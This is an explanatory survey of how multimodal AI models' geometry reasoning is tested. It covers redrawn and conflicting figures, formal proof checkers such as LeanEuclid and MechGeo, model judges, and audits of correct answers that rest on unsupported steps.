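A model can fail on a redrawn figure just because it reads the new drawing badly. In *GeoDANO*, Cho, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that the image-processing components common in general-purpose models handle basic geometric features poorly and don't carry over well between diagram styles.

Rotation may also cause errors. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating one would give the other. When the correct answer was yes, GPT-5.2 said so for 99% of photographs but only 53% of printed letters, which are closer to geometry figures. Yet rotating the figures in MathLens did not hurt the performance of o3 or Claude Sonnet 4. Recognising a rotation and reading a rotated figure are evidently different skills, and MathLens also kept the letters in its figures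 upright.

The best way to control for style is to compare two figures from the same renderer. The MathLens solver starts from random coordinates, so a tester could run it twice on each problem and keep the pairs that differ clearly in length or angle but have the same configuration. Both figures would be equally unfamiliar. Using similar line widths and label sizes and avoiding very narrow angles would help make them equally readable.

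Simple questions about each drawing can catch the remaining misreadings. For the circle problem, a tester might ask which arc C is on and which angle the 100° label belongs to, then calculate the rates only for problems where the model answers these questions correctly for both drawings. MathLens includes about seven such questions per problem. On its rendered figures, o3 answered between 93% and 100% of them correctly, depending on the type of relation, but solved only 61.4% of the problems. Each question has two options, so guessing can raise the scores on these questions.

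A test of whether a model measures the diagram also needs questions about the accidental features themselves. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (2025) includes suitable ones, such as whether a drawn angle is acute. A model that can't tell that angle AOB, drawn at 64°, is acute is unlikely to answer 32° even if it tends to measure, so its low display rate would be little evidence of how it reasons.

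Finally, a model sometimes changes its answer even when the figure is unchanged, so the tester should give it the original drawing several times and use the results as a baseline. If the model repeats a correct answer on 95% of second attempts at an unchanged figure, a stability rate of 94% on redrawn figures is no evidence that it relied on accidental features.

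## What do models do when the drawing and the stated facts disagree?

Suppose the text of the circle problem puts C on the minor arc, but the figure shows it on the major arc. A solver may normally take C's position from either source, but here the text leads to 130° and the figure to 50°. A figure that is only out of scale does not cause this problem, because its labels take precedence over its appearance.

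When the text and the figure contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but no theorem can show which. A solver who uses both without saying so can derive any conclusion. A sound solver should notice the conflict, report it, and then follow any rule the tester has given for such cases. Without a rule, the best answer is conditional: 130° if the text is correct about C, and 50° if the figure is. That answer gets no credit if the answer key contains a single number.

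### Text first or figure first

In *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction*, Dai, Cabral and colleagues (2026) give the text precedence when it conflicts with relations read from the figure. One program lists these relations, and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that can't see images, solves the problem from the text and the list. They prompt the model to reconstruct the figure from the text alone if it can. Otherwise, it may use the list and the pixel coordinates of the points to work out relative positions, but it may not calculate with the coordinates. When the text calls ABCD a rectangle, the system also adds the parallel and perpendicular sides from the definition, however the sides look in the figure.

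*BiNSGPS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resolves contradictions by letting a multimodal model change or delete statements while the points, lines, circles and positions from the figure stay fixed. A specialised program first finds the points, lines and circles and records relations such as which points lie on which lines. The multimodal model reads the text and corrects its reading against these results. A symbolic solver then applies theorems. If it reaches a contradiction, it stops and returns the conflicting statements to the model for revision.

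In one of their examples, the task is to find "the area of the rhombus". The system first named the rhombus ABCD, but in the figure B is the point where the diagonals cross. After the solver failed to complete a step, the model rechecked the figure and renamed the rhombus AEDC. Its half-diagonals are 12 and 7, so its area is ½ × 24 × 14 = 168. The problem's text never named the corners, so the figure conflicted only with the system's misreading.

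With Qwen3-VL-Plus (2025) as the multimodal model, adding this kind of correction raised accuracy from 73.3% to 80.4% on Geometry3K and from 72.1% to 75.6% on PGPS9K. The gains show that the figure can help correct a misreading, but not that it should be trusted over the stated facts when the two really do disagree. Dai and colleagues didn't test their rule on such problems either, because they removed problems with mismatched text and figures from their benchmark.

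The two rules conflict less often than one might expect, because Dai and colleagues still use the figure for positions that the text leaves open, and BiNSGPS takes only the basic objects and their positions from the figure, not equalities or right angles. They conflict when the text states a position that the figure contradicts. If the text puts D on side BC and the figure shows it on AC, Dai and colleagues' rule follows the text, while BiNSGPS follows the figure.

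Whether a solver should trust the text or its reading of the figure depends on where errors usually come from. Dai and colleagues checked their figure-reading program on 105 exam problems from 2025, and it got every relation they examined right on 81 of them. Because it failed on nearly a quarter of the problems, it makes sense to let the text overrule it. The program in BiNSGPS scored about 99% on individual relations in simpler figures, so errors there were more likely to come from reading the text. Neither result shows how a solver should handle a misprint in an exam.

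### One reversed relation

In *ChitraMiti*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) present 12,874 geometry problems in Bengali, each with a figure, a question and a description of the figure written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. To make the description conflict with the figure, they reversed one spatial relation in the description for 200 of the 1,000 test problems, for example by changing "perpendicular" to "parallel" or "inside" to "outside". They left the figure, the question, the numbers and the answer key unchanged.

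The table shows final-answer accuracy. The first two columns of results cover all 1,000 test problems, and the last covers the 200 altered ones.

| Model | Figure only | Figure and original description | Figure and altered description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 27.0% | 29.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B (2026) | 28.7% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 13.8% | 16.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 26.5% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
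| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 16.8% | 19.2% | 17.0% |

Every model was less accurate with the altered descriptions, by 2.2 to 12.0 points. But Reza and colleagues give no score for the same 200 problems with their original descriptions. Those problems all contain a relation that can be reversed, and they may be harder than the rest. With only 200 problems, chance could also easily produce GPT-4o-mini's drop of 2.2 points.

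Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the altered problems but got 77.5% of them wrong. Because it had already failed 70.1% of the full set with correct descriptions, most of its failures must have causes other than the altered text. These results don't support Reza and colleagues' conclusion that the altered text misled even the strongest model on most problems.

The figure-only scores make a better baseline. A model that detected the false relation and ignored the description should do about as well as it does with no description. GPT-4o-mini did, while the other four scored between 2.3 and 7.5 points below their figure-only results. This suggests a false relation lowers scores more than losing a useful description does, though the difference in problem sets affects this comparison too.

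Half of the altered problems swapped "perpendicular" and "parallel". One originally stated that AB is perpendicular to BC, and its answer was 90°. After the change to "parallel", Gemma answered 0°, although the figure showed a clear right angle. Gemma could have found the mistake without the figure, because two different lines through B can't be parallel.

A change in the other direction may not produce a true contradiction. Under a strict convention, lines that look parallel but carry no arrow marks could still be perpendicular, so a solver who follows a description that calls them perpendicular breaks no rule. Swaps of "above" and "below" are unambiguous, but they seldom affect the answer to a geometry problem. Gemma scored 32.5% on the 40 problems of that kind, close to its usual 34.0%.

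The prompt told the models to use the figure and the description together and to give only the final answer, within 64 tokens (roughly, word fragments). It did not specify which source should take precedence if the two disagreed, and it left no room to report a conflict. Reza and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the effect on accuracy and propose asking models directly whether the text and the image match.

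### Noticing a conflict, and choosing a side

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, tested whether models mention conflicts. They took 500 photographs with questions and paired each photograph with a text that supported a different answer. For comparison, they also paired conflicting texts and conflicting images. The models, including GPT-4o (2024), recognised about 90% of conflicts between two sources of the same kind, but in the worst case only 3% of those between a text and an image. The models could find conflicts between two images, so poor vision alone doesn't explain the difference.

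Telling the models to report any conflict helped, as did asking whether the two sources would give the same answer, but neither closed the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how much internal weight models give each source. In LLaVA-NeXT, an open model from 2024, text contributed more than images, and artificially increasing the weight on the image made the model detect more conflicts.

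The order of the image and the text also affects which one a model follows. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told three small open models to answer from an image, then showed them the image and a conflicting description in either order. The models followed the image 12.1 to 28.1 percentage points more often when it came last. Idefics3-8B (2024), for example, followed the image 66.9% of the time when the description came last and 95.0% when the image did. With an unrelated description, the order changed the results by less than three points.

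When Li and colleagues added an instruction to prioritise the image in a conflict, the order effect was still between 89% and 145% of its original size. A system that relies on a sentence in its prompt to say which source takes precedence, as Dai and colleagues' does, should therefore be tested with the evidence in both orders.

The position of the instructions matters as well. An earlier study, *Words or Vision*, found that putting the image last made a model follow the text more. Li and colleagues (2025) noticed that this study had moved the task instructions along with the text. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 807 examples. Putting the image last lowered the share of answers that followed the image by 28.6 points when the instructions moved with the text, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed in place.

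These experiments used photographs, but they are relevant to interpreting ChitraMiti's results. Reza and colleagues always put the figure before the description, the order that favoured the text in Li and colleagues' main tests. The drops might have been smaller with the description first.

### From conflicting problems to ordinary ones

When the text and the figure don't conflict, a model's preference for one over the other needn't affect its answer. A model that always follows the text in a conflict may still correctly read from the figure which arc C lies on when the text doesn't say. A model that follows the figure may use more than the figure guarantees. It may rely on the drawing for C's arc and also for the apparent equality of AC and BC, which the text doesn't mention and a conflict test doesn't check.

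A conflict test is more informative about what happens when one source contains a mistake. A model can introduce such a mistake itself while solving an ordinary problem. For example, it might start by writing that C is on the major arc when the figure shows it on the minor arc. If it then trusts written statements over the image, it is unlikely to catch the error.

To interpret a result, the tester also needs to know that the model can use each source separately. Li and colleagues checked this by giving their models the image alone and the text alone. As with off-scale figures, the tester should choose numbers that make it possible to tell from the answer how the model reached it. In the circle problem, for example, the figure could show C on the minor arc and label angle AOB 100°, while the text gives that angle as 84°. A solver that takes account of the arc answers 130° if it uses the label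 and 138° if it uses the text. A solver that halves the angle without considering the arc answers 50° or 42°.

### When memory overrides the figure

A model that answers 50° or 42° has followed a familiar pattern that neither the text nor the figure supports here. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, show how strong such patterns can be. They altered pictures of well-known things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked models to count. The questions were neutral, so the only conflict was between the image and what the model had learned in training.

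Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy across seven kinds of image. The familiar but wrong answer made up 75.70% of responses, and other errors made up only 7.25%. Ordinary miscounting would have produced more varied mistakes.

The material closest to geometry was a set of optical illusions in which models judged whether two lines were parallel or two circles were the same size. In the altered versions, the correct answer was the opposite of the answer to the well-known illusion, and the models got only 23.74% right. Across the original and altered versions together, they scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing.

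Vo and colleagues also have evidence that the models' image-processing components captured the changes. A simple classifier could identify the number of legs from the output of such components with 95.26% accuracy. Removing the background, which had provided clues to the subject's identity, raised the five models' average accuracy to 38.14%. Asking the models to double-check or to rely only on the image made little difference.

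GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025, behaved similarly. Newer models may be less susceptible. When Zhu and colleagues tested 2026 models with paired images, the models seldom repeated an answer after the image changed.

Memory can also override a written description. Dai and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro some older benchmark problems with faulty descriptions of the figures in place of the images. One description contained no angle measurements, but the model wrote that the figure showed a 135° angle, as the original did. They suspect that the model had seen the problem in training. Its "correction" brought the premises closer to the real problem and could have earned credit, even though nothing in its input supported the number.

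### Figures that models draw for themselves

Some models can draw a new figure partway through a solution, for instance to add a helpful line. Such a figure should never override the problem. It adds no premises beyond what the construction guarantees, and a bad drawing can make a false statement look true, as in the false proof that every triangle is isosceles.

*Thinking with Constructions* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where MathCanvas-7B (2025) drew straight lines as curves and missed intersections, then inferred properties from its drawing that the real figure doesn't have. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

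In one of the problems, two circles with centres O₁ and O₂ and radii r₁ and r₂ touch externally at P. A tangent to the first circle at B cuts the second at C and D, and the line BP meets the second circle again at A. The solver must find (BC × BD)/(BA × BP). Both products equal the power of B with respect to the second circle, so the ratio is 1, and no extra lines are needed. The construction in the failed example extends O₁O₂ to meet the second circle again at E, then requires a line tangent to both circles that touches the second at E. No drawing program could carry out this instruction, because no such line exists. The tangent at E is perpendicular to O₁O₂ and lies r₁ + 2r₂ from O₁, which is more than r₁, so it can't touch the first circle.

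Zhao and colleagues avoid the drawing problem in their training method. When a model's written construction matches the reference solution, they supply a correct diagram instead of having the model draw one. Hu and colleagues use GeoGebra, which also prevents crooked lines, but the model still has to request a possible construction.

Drawing errors also occur outside MathCanvas. *UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 30 models on 3,000 visual problems, 200 of them in geometry. Models usually did worse when they drew an intermediate image before answering than when they answered directly. Mistakes in the image often carried over into the answer, particularly in tasks with strict structural constraints. Drawing did help with some spatial tasks, visual illusions and multi-step puzzles.

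Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o give two scores, one for how well the intermediate images carry out the intended drawing and one for how well the final answer fits the image and the question. Diagnosing geometry errors requires both scores, because a model can reason correctly from a distorted figure and give an answer that fits the drawing but not the problem.

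## How can each step of a solution be checked against what the diagram permits?

Scores on final answers, even with redrawn or contradictory figures, can't show which line of a solution went wrong. To find that line, a tester has to check where each claim comes from.

Suppose a problem states that triangle ABC has an area of 24 and asks for the area of triangle ABD. The figure shows D on side BC, between B and C, with matching hash marks on BD and DC. AD looks perpendicular to BC, but there is no square at D. A model writes a solution in six steps:

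| Step | Claim | Source | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D is between B and C, so the areas of ABD and ADC add up to 24 | Configuration and text | Yes |
| 2 | BD = DC | Mark | Yes |
| 3 | AD is perpendicular to BC | Nothing | No |
| 4 | The areas are ½ · BD · AD and ½ · DC · AD | Theorem, applied to step 3 | Only from step 3 |
| 5 | The two areas are equal | Steps 2 and 4 | Yes, and it is also true without step 3 |
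| 6 | The area of ABD is 12 | Steps 1 and 5 | Yes |

The tester splits the solution into steps with one claim each, labels the source of each claim, and checks whether the claim follows from that source. The labels depend on which convention applies. For example, step 1 is allowed under the GRE's rules but not under a rule that accepts only what the text states.

Step 3 can be tested with B at (0, 0), D at (4, 0), C at (8, 0) and A at (4, 6), which makes AD perpendicular to BC. Moving A to (7, 6) keeps the area of ABC, the marks and the configuration the same, but AD is no longer perpendicular to BC and is now about 6.7 long. The formula in step 4 then gives about 13.4 for the area of ABD, but the true area is still 12. Steps 5 and 6 still hold because both triangles have the same height, measured from A to the line BC.

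Step 4 is wrong only because it relies on step 3, so a tester counting mistakes should count only the step that introduced the bad premise. It also helps to record separately whether a claim follows from the steps the solution cites and whether it follows from the problem. Step 4 passes only the first test, while step 5 passes both.

A computer can test a claim on many random drawings that fit the problem, and a single drawing in which the claim fails disproves it. Holding in every drawing tested is good evidence for the claim but not a proof. *VeriGeo* (2026), which describes a generator of geometry questions, warns that rounding errors can let an incorrect configuration pass within the check's tolerance. The generator therefore also writes the constraints as equations and solves them algebraically.

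### LeanEuclid

Proving that a claim follows requires a formal language. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if its small core, the kernel, can verify every step. *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) implements a variant of system E in Lean and uses it to build LeanEuclid, a collection of 173 theorems with formal proofs. The theorems include the 48 propositions in Book I of the *Elements* and 125 from UniGeo, a set of school geometry problems.

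A proof in LeanEuclid can leave out roughly what Euclid leaves out. In Proposition 1, the step that takes a crossing point of two circles requires the circles to cross. Lean first checks whether the established facts include this crossing. If they don't, it calls an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The solver receives the known facts, the rules that create no new objects, and the negation of the missing fact. If these can't all be true, the missing fact must hold and the proof continues. Otherwise the step fails.

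Murphy and colleagues don't let the solver add points or lines when it fills a gap, because they regard construction as the creative part of a proof. But besides reading the figure, the solver can still apply the rules for lengths and angles, and it can split a problem into cases, which Avigad and colleagues excluded from their "direct consequences". A solution that skips a short calculation could therefore pass as if the missing part had been visible in the diagram.

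Step 3 of the area solution would fail, because the known facts allow A to be at (7, 6). But a valid step can also fail. When Murphy and colleagues used the same solver to compare theorem statements, it couldn't confirm 3 of the 19 statements that people judged correct.

The formal versions of Euclid's proofs follow his text closely. Murphy and colleagues find only one omission questionable, in Proposition 24, where Euclid proves an easy case and leaves out a harder one.

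Language models did much worse at writing formal statements and proofs for the checker. The tests, from January 2024, used GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which are both long out of date. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 translated 18.9% of theorem statements correctly, and GPT-4V, which also saw the diagrams, translated 21.0%. Given the correct formal statement and a proof in words, they wrote complete formal proofs for 18.8% and 23.1% of the problems, respectively.

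The text of the UniGeo problems leaves out facts that the figures supply, so Murphy and colleagues added the missing details by hand when they included the problems in the collection. When checking a solution, Lean can use only what the formal statement contains, so whoever writes that statement decides which features of the figure a solution may use.

### Coordinates instead of diagram rules

*Euclean* (2026) objects that handing "obvious" facts to an outside solver "hides logical steps". This seems only partly fair, because LeanEuclid can list the gaps in a proof, so a reader can see what the solver had to supply, but not how. The solver's results must also be taken partly on trust, since Lean can't fully certify them, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

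*Euclean*'s alternative is to treat the plane as pairs of real numbers and use Lean's standard mathematical library. Two circles with positive radii r₁ and r₂, whose centres are a distance d apart, cross if

|r₁ − r₂| < d < r₁ + r₂.

In Euclid's Proposition 1, both radii equal d, so the condition becomes 0 < d < 2d, which is true whenever the two starting points are different. The prover has to state and prove this instead of leaving it to a solver, so the proofs can be very long. *Euclean* includes a machine-written proof of well over a hundred lines for a small problem about an isosceles triangle.

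*Euclean* finds the conditions that a problem leaves unstated by having a language model sketch a proof first. For instance, if the sketch adds the areas of triangles ABP and ACP to get the area of ABC, then P must lie between B and C, and the model adds that condition to the formal statement. This is a sensible way to interpret a loosely worded problem, but it would be dangerous for checking a solution. If the solution needed AD to be perpendicular to BC, the model could add that to the givens. A tester should therefore have the problem translated into a formal statement before the translator sees the solution.

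The translations were often wrong. Expert annotators accepted the first translation by DeepSeek-V3 (2024) for 48.9% of 180 competition problems, and at least one of five translations for 73.3%.

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MECHGEO*, combine geometric and algebraic proof. A language model plans the proof as a series of geometric lemmas, then converts selected ones into polynomial equations. Suppose the hypotheses are p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 and the goal is q = 0. Algebra software looks for polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

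q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ.

Wherever all the p's are zero, q must be zero too. Lean can verify the identity itself, so there is no need to trust the software.

The area problem shows how little this can take. Put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0), D at (d, 0) and A at (x, y), with D between B and C and A above the line. The hash marks give p = 2d − c = 0. Twice the area of ABD is dy, and twice the area of ADC is (c − d)y. Their difference is

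q = dy − (c − d)y = y(2d − c) = y · p,

so the areas are equal. No right angle appears anywhere in this proof. For AD to be perpendicular to BC, x would have to equal d, and the givens place no such restriction on x.

Planning the proof geometrically keeps the algebra manageable. For Problem 1 of the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it replaced a system of 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables with several small systems of at most 10 variables each. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) as the language model, MechGeo proved 73 of 231 formal statements. It proved 29 without the outside algebra software, and 19 when the tools for converting geometry into polynomials were also removed. With GPT-5.6-Sol (July 2026) and all the tools, it proved 175.

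*Euclean* translates problems and MechGeo also proves them, but neither checks a solution that somebody else has written. A new proof that triangle ABD has area 12 doesn't show whether step 3 is valid. The tester has to submit that step as a separate theorem, claiming that AD is perpendicular to BC under the problem's conditions. MechGeo would be well suited to this because it also tries to refute each statement with explicit coordinates, and Lean checks the refutation. Here, placing A at (7, 6) would refute the claim.

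### AlphaGeometry's numerical drawing

AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for olympiad geometry, uses a language model to suggest extra points and a symbolic engine to derive facts from rules. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, rebuilt the engine and documented how the original works. The original engine gives the points random coordinates to produce one numerical drawing. When a rule depends on whether two triangles have the same orientation, or which side a point is on, the engine checks the coordinates. The rebuilt engine has to derive that a point lies on a line or circle and can't just take it from the drawing. This is close to Manders's rule that exact facts come from the argument and co-exact facts from the figure.

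The engine needs the drawing because of how it measures angles. It records how far one line must turn anticlockwise to lie along another, and it counts half a turn as no turn. In the circle problem, with A at the lower left and B at the lower right, line CA must turn 50° to reach line CB. This holds whether C is on the major arc, where angle ACB is 50°, or on the minor arc, where it is 130°. One rule can therefore cover both arcs, but the engine needs the drawing to tell, for example, whether two triangles with matching angles are similar or only mirror images in shape.

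Relying on one drawing isn't sound in general, because another correct drawing may position the points differently. Sicca and colleagues found an example in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 2 of the 2009 IMO. The proof adds a point D where two circles cross. The circles cross twice, and the software picked one crossing at random without indicating this. If D is the other crossing, at least one later step is false, and the engine can't finish the proof.

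This doesn't undermine the theorem. A prover may add whichever crossing point is useful, since D isn't in the problem statement. But the written proof has to identify the point, and the choice must be shown to work in every drawing the problem allows.

A 2025 discussion on the Lean community's chat site, *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation*, raised the same objection about orientation. The person who started it also claimed that one of the engine's rules, about four points on a circle, was wrong, but two days later acknowledged having misread the angle notation. The rule is false for ordinary angles, which can be 50° at one point and 130° at another, but true for angles between whole lines. *Euclean* repeats the original accusation in an appendix, so that item on its list of faults is mistaken. Another item on the list is that AlphaGeometry checks conditions such as three points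 not being in line by inspecting an internal graph instead of proving them.

*Newclid*'s remedy is to write orientation checks into the proof. AlphaGeometry2 does this too (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*). Its proofs can state that two triangles have the same orientation, that two points are distinct, or that one length is less than another. A reader can then see which conditions came from the drawing, and the proof holds for every drawing that meets them.

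When the figure is one of an exam problem's premises, that may be all a tester needs, as long as the engine's drawing has the same configuration as the printed one. Comparing lengths is the exception, because the GRE doesn't let solvers compare separate segments by eye.

According to *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (2012), algebraic provers generate their own conditions to exclude degenerate cases in which the proof might break down. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a theorem may still hold in a case they exclude.

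### What a checker misses without the order of points

*Reliable Proof Generation with LLMs via Analogical Retrieval and Symbolic Verification* (Sultan, Stern and Shahaf, 2025) describes a checker that comes closer to step-by-step labelling. A model receives a problem in words and in a formal language, without the figure. It writes each step as a named theorem with its premises and conclusion. The checker rejects a step if its premises don't follow from the problem or the earlier steps.

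In one of their examples, the model applied a theorem about right triangles to triangle BCD, citing a right angle at C. The checker reported that nothing had established this angle. The givens do imply a right angle at D, so the model may simply have named the wrong corner. It had no figure, so it can't have judged the angle by appearance, but the checker would have returned the same message for a model that did.

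Sultan and colleagues also describe a mistake about arcs. A model wrote that

BOD + BOA = AOD

when the correct relation was

BOD = BOA + AOD.

They attribute such errors to the missing figure and don't report that the checker accepted this one. The error still illustrates what a checker can't decide from incomplete information.

A circle with centre O has points B at 0°, A at 40° and D at 110°, measured anticlockwise. Angle BOA is 40°, AOD is 70° and BOD is 110°, so BOD = BOA + AOD. If D is at 290° instead, BOD is 70° and AOD is 110°, so AOD = BOA + BOD. If the problem's formal description states only that A, B and D lie on a circle around O, it fits both drawings. A checker that accepts only what follows from the description would then reject both equations, including the one that is correct for the problem's diagram, while a checker that accepts anything consistent with the description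 would also accept the wrong one.

*FormalGeo* (2023), which introduced the formal language that Sultan and colleagues use, records the order of points around a circle. That order alone doesn't settle this case, because it is B, A, D anticlockwise in both drawings. To conclude that BOD = BOA + AOD, LeanEuclid's rule for adding angles requires that A be on the same side of line OB as D, and on the same side of line OD as B. When D is at 290°, it is on the opposite side of line OB from A, so the rule doesn't apply.

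Sultan and colleagues note that an angle's name can also be ambiguous, since "angle DOB" may mean either the smaller angle between OD and OB or the larger one that completes the full turn. Their checker treats DOB and BOD as the same angle, so the order of the letters can't show which one is meant.

### Errors in translation

A formal checker that always judges its input correctly can still give the wrong verdict on the original problem if the formal statement doesn't match that problem. Shen and colleagues had three experts review 200 formal statements that Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) wrote within MechGeo. The experts accepted 157 as faithful, but MechGeo then refuted 22 of those, revealing errors about order or degenerate cases that the experts had missed.

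MechGeo refuted the formal translations of 14 of 43 older IMO problems. One required ABCD to be a parallelogram but allowed it to collapse into a line, with B and C at the same point. In a translation from another collection, two points meant to be on the sides of a triangle could lie beyond the ends of those sides. Human readers assume the missing conditions without noticing. After experts added them, MechGeo proved all 14 IMO statements.

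Those errors made true theorems look false, but other errors let false steps pass. Suppose the area problem also gave AB = 13 and AC = 15, and the translator mistakenly recorded a right-angle mark at D. Since D is the midpoint of BC, a right angle there would force AB to equal AC. This would contradict the given lengths, and a prover could derive anything from the contradiction. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue in *ProofGate* that published pass rates for Lean provers mix up whether the proof is valid, whether the translation is accurate and whether the problem is vacuous. In Shen and colleagues' test, MechGeo proved 17 of the 43 statements that the experts had rejected as unfaithful.

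The solution may need translating too, and a single rejection is then weak evidence that the model reasoned badly. In Sultan and colleagues' experiments, syntax errors were the most common reason for rejecting a proof. With randomly chosen example proofs in the prompt, GPT-5 (2025) produced an accepted proof for 44% of 50 problems on its first attempt, and for 80% when it could retry after feedback.

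The table sets out what each formal method needs.

| Method | Input | Where translation can fail |
|---|---|---|
| LeanEuclid | Formal statement, including the permitted features, and formal proof | The statement omits or invents a feature |
| *Euclean* | Problem text that includes everything the figure adds | The language model adds too many or too few conditions |
| MechGeo | Problem text, with each step to be checked submitted as a separate theorem | The statement omits the order of points or allows degenerate cases |
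| AlphaGeometry | Construction in its own language, from which it makes a drawing | The drawing's configuration differs from the printed figure's |
| Sultan and colleagues' checker | Formal description of the problem and a list of theorem applications | The description omits positions, or the solution breaks the format |

### Using a language model as the judge

A tester can avoid translation by giving another multimodal model the problem, the figure, the convention and the solution in ordinary prose, and asking it to label every step. This is faster, since the model can assess a whole solution in one response, while MechGeo's prover may work for two hours on a single statement. A model can also attempt any kind of problem, whereas AlphaGeometry2's language can express only 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, excluding, for example, those involving inequalities or three dimensions.

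The judge can also make mistakes that a formal checker can't. It may misread the figure, or repeat the solver's mistake and accept step 3 because AD looks perpendicular. It can also be too strict, as Yue and Qu suspected GPT-5.4 was when it rejected facts about the configuration.

MechGeo itself relies on a model judge for the one thing Lean can't verify, which is whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. GPT-5.6-Sol rates each statement as consistent (1), partially consistent (0.5) or inconsistent (0). The program combines this rating with the share of the statement's points that the original text mentions:

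score = 0.7 × rating + 0.3 × share of points mentioned.

A score of 0.6 passes, so a partially consistent statement passes if the original text mentions at least five sixths of its points. The experts still rejected 43 of the 200 statements after up to two rounds of revision guided by this judge. The rejections were of whole problem statements, so they don't measure how often a judge would mislabel a step in a solution.

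A tester can measure that with pairs of figures. For example, the area solution could be shown once with the original figure and once with a square added at D. Step 3 is unsupported in the first version and permitted in the second. A judge that accepts the step both times is relying on how the figure looks or failing to notice the square, and one that rejects it both times is too strict or has missed the square. The tester can also have the model split the solution into claims and propose a source for each, then use random drawings or a formal prover to test the claims the model has accepted.

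## How often do correct answers rest on unsupported steps?

Published estimates of how many correct answers contain faulty steps range from about 15% to more than 90%. The low figure comes from strong 2025 models on school exam problems, and the high one from a small model on problems that a symbolic solver had mostly failed to solve. Both figures count faults of every kind, including arithmetic slips and misused theorems, not just unsupported steps.

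### An audit of 195 correct answers

Yue and Qu published the high figure in September 2026. They gave 441 hard problems from FormalGeo-7K to a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B (2024). Instead of diagrams, the model received a plain-English list of the starting facts from each problem's text and diagram. It wrote 16 solutions per problem. On average, 24.2% of its answers were correct, and for 68.9% of the problems at least one of the 16 was correct.

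The audit covered 195 problems with at least one correct answer. For each problem, Yue and Qu took the correct-answer solution that a separate scoring model rated most likely to be right. They then used GPT-5.4 (2026) to look for the first step that the listed facts didn't support. Its prompt didn't include the correct answer or indicate whether the solution had reached it. GPT-5.4 classified 12 solutions as supported, 181 as refuted and 2 as uncertain, so it accepted the derivation behind only 6% of the correct answers. It also refuted all 195 wrong-answer solutions that it checked for comparison.

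In many of the refuted solutions, the first error was to assume that points lay on one line or circle, that lines were parallel or perpendicular, or that lengths were equal. Others used a theorem without establishing its conditions, or chose the minor arc over the major one without proof. Arithmetic slips were less common. The solver had no diagram, so appearance can't have misled it, although Yue and Qu describe some of the relations as assumed from the diagram. The model probably filled in relations that often hold in similar problems, and a multimodal model that states the same unsupported relation may be doing the same thing.

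The verdicts have had only light checking. People reviewed 20 and agreed with all of them, but these covered the 12 supported solutions and only 8 of the refuted ones. Agreement on those 8 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 68% for refuted solutions. A second model, Claude Fable 5 (2026), agreed with GPT-5.4 on 33 of 34 verdicts.

About 12% of the refutations may have been too strict, because they depended on configuration facts the list left open. If that share holds for the 181 correct-answer solutions, about 22 of them are affected. Counting all 22 as supported would raise the total to 34 of 195, or 17%, which is still low.

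Yue and Qu's choice of one solution per problem matters more, because a problem the model solved once in 16 attempts counts as much as one it solved every time. In 38 of the 195 problems, only one of the 16 answers was correct, and that answer is more likely to have been luck. The 6% describes these selected solutions to hard problems, and Yue and Qu rightly don't present it as a rate for all correct answers.

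### Step scores on school exam problems

*GeoLaux* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 2,186 problems from Chinese high school entrance exams, this time with the figures. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) marked each step of every solution right or wrong. It had a reference solution but accepted other valid methods. The table's last column is the share of correct answers with at least one step marked wrong, calculated from the other two columns. The results for o3 come from a sample of 330 problems.

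| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and no faulty step | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91.2% | 77.8% | 15% |
| o3 (2025) | 92.4% | 78.5% | 15% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 92.8% | 72.9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking (2025) | 81.7% | 56.5% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 83.7% | 51.9% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 57.8% | 13.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 46.1% | 6.7% | 85% |

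Correct answers contained a faulty step more often when the problem had a longer solution. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 10% when the reference solution had up to four steps to 30% when it had 13 or more.

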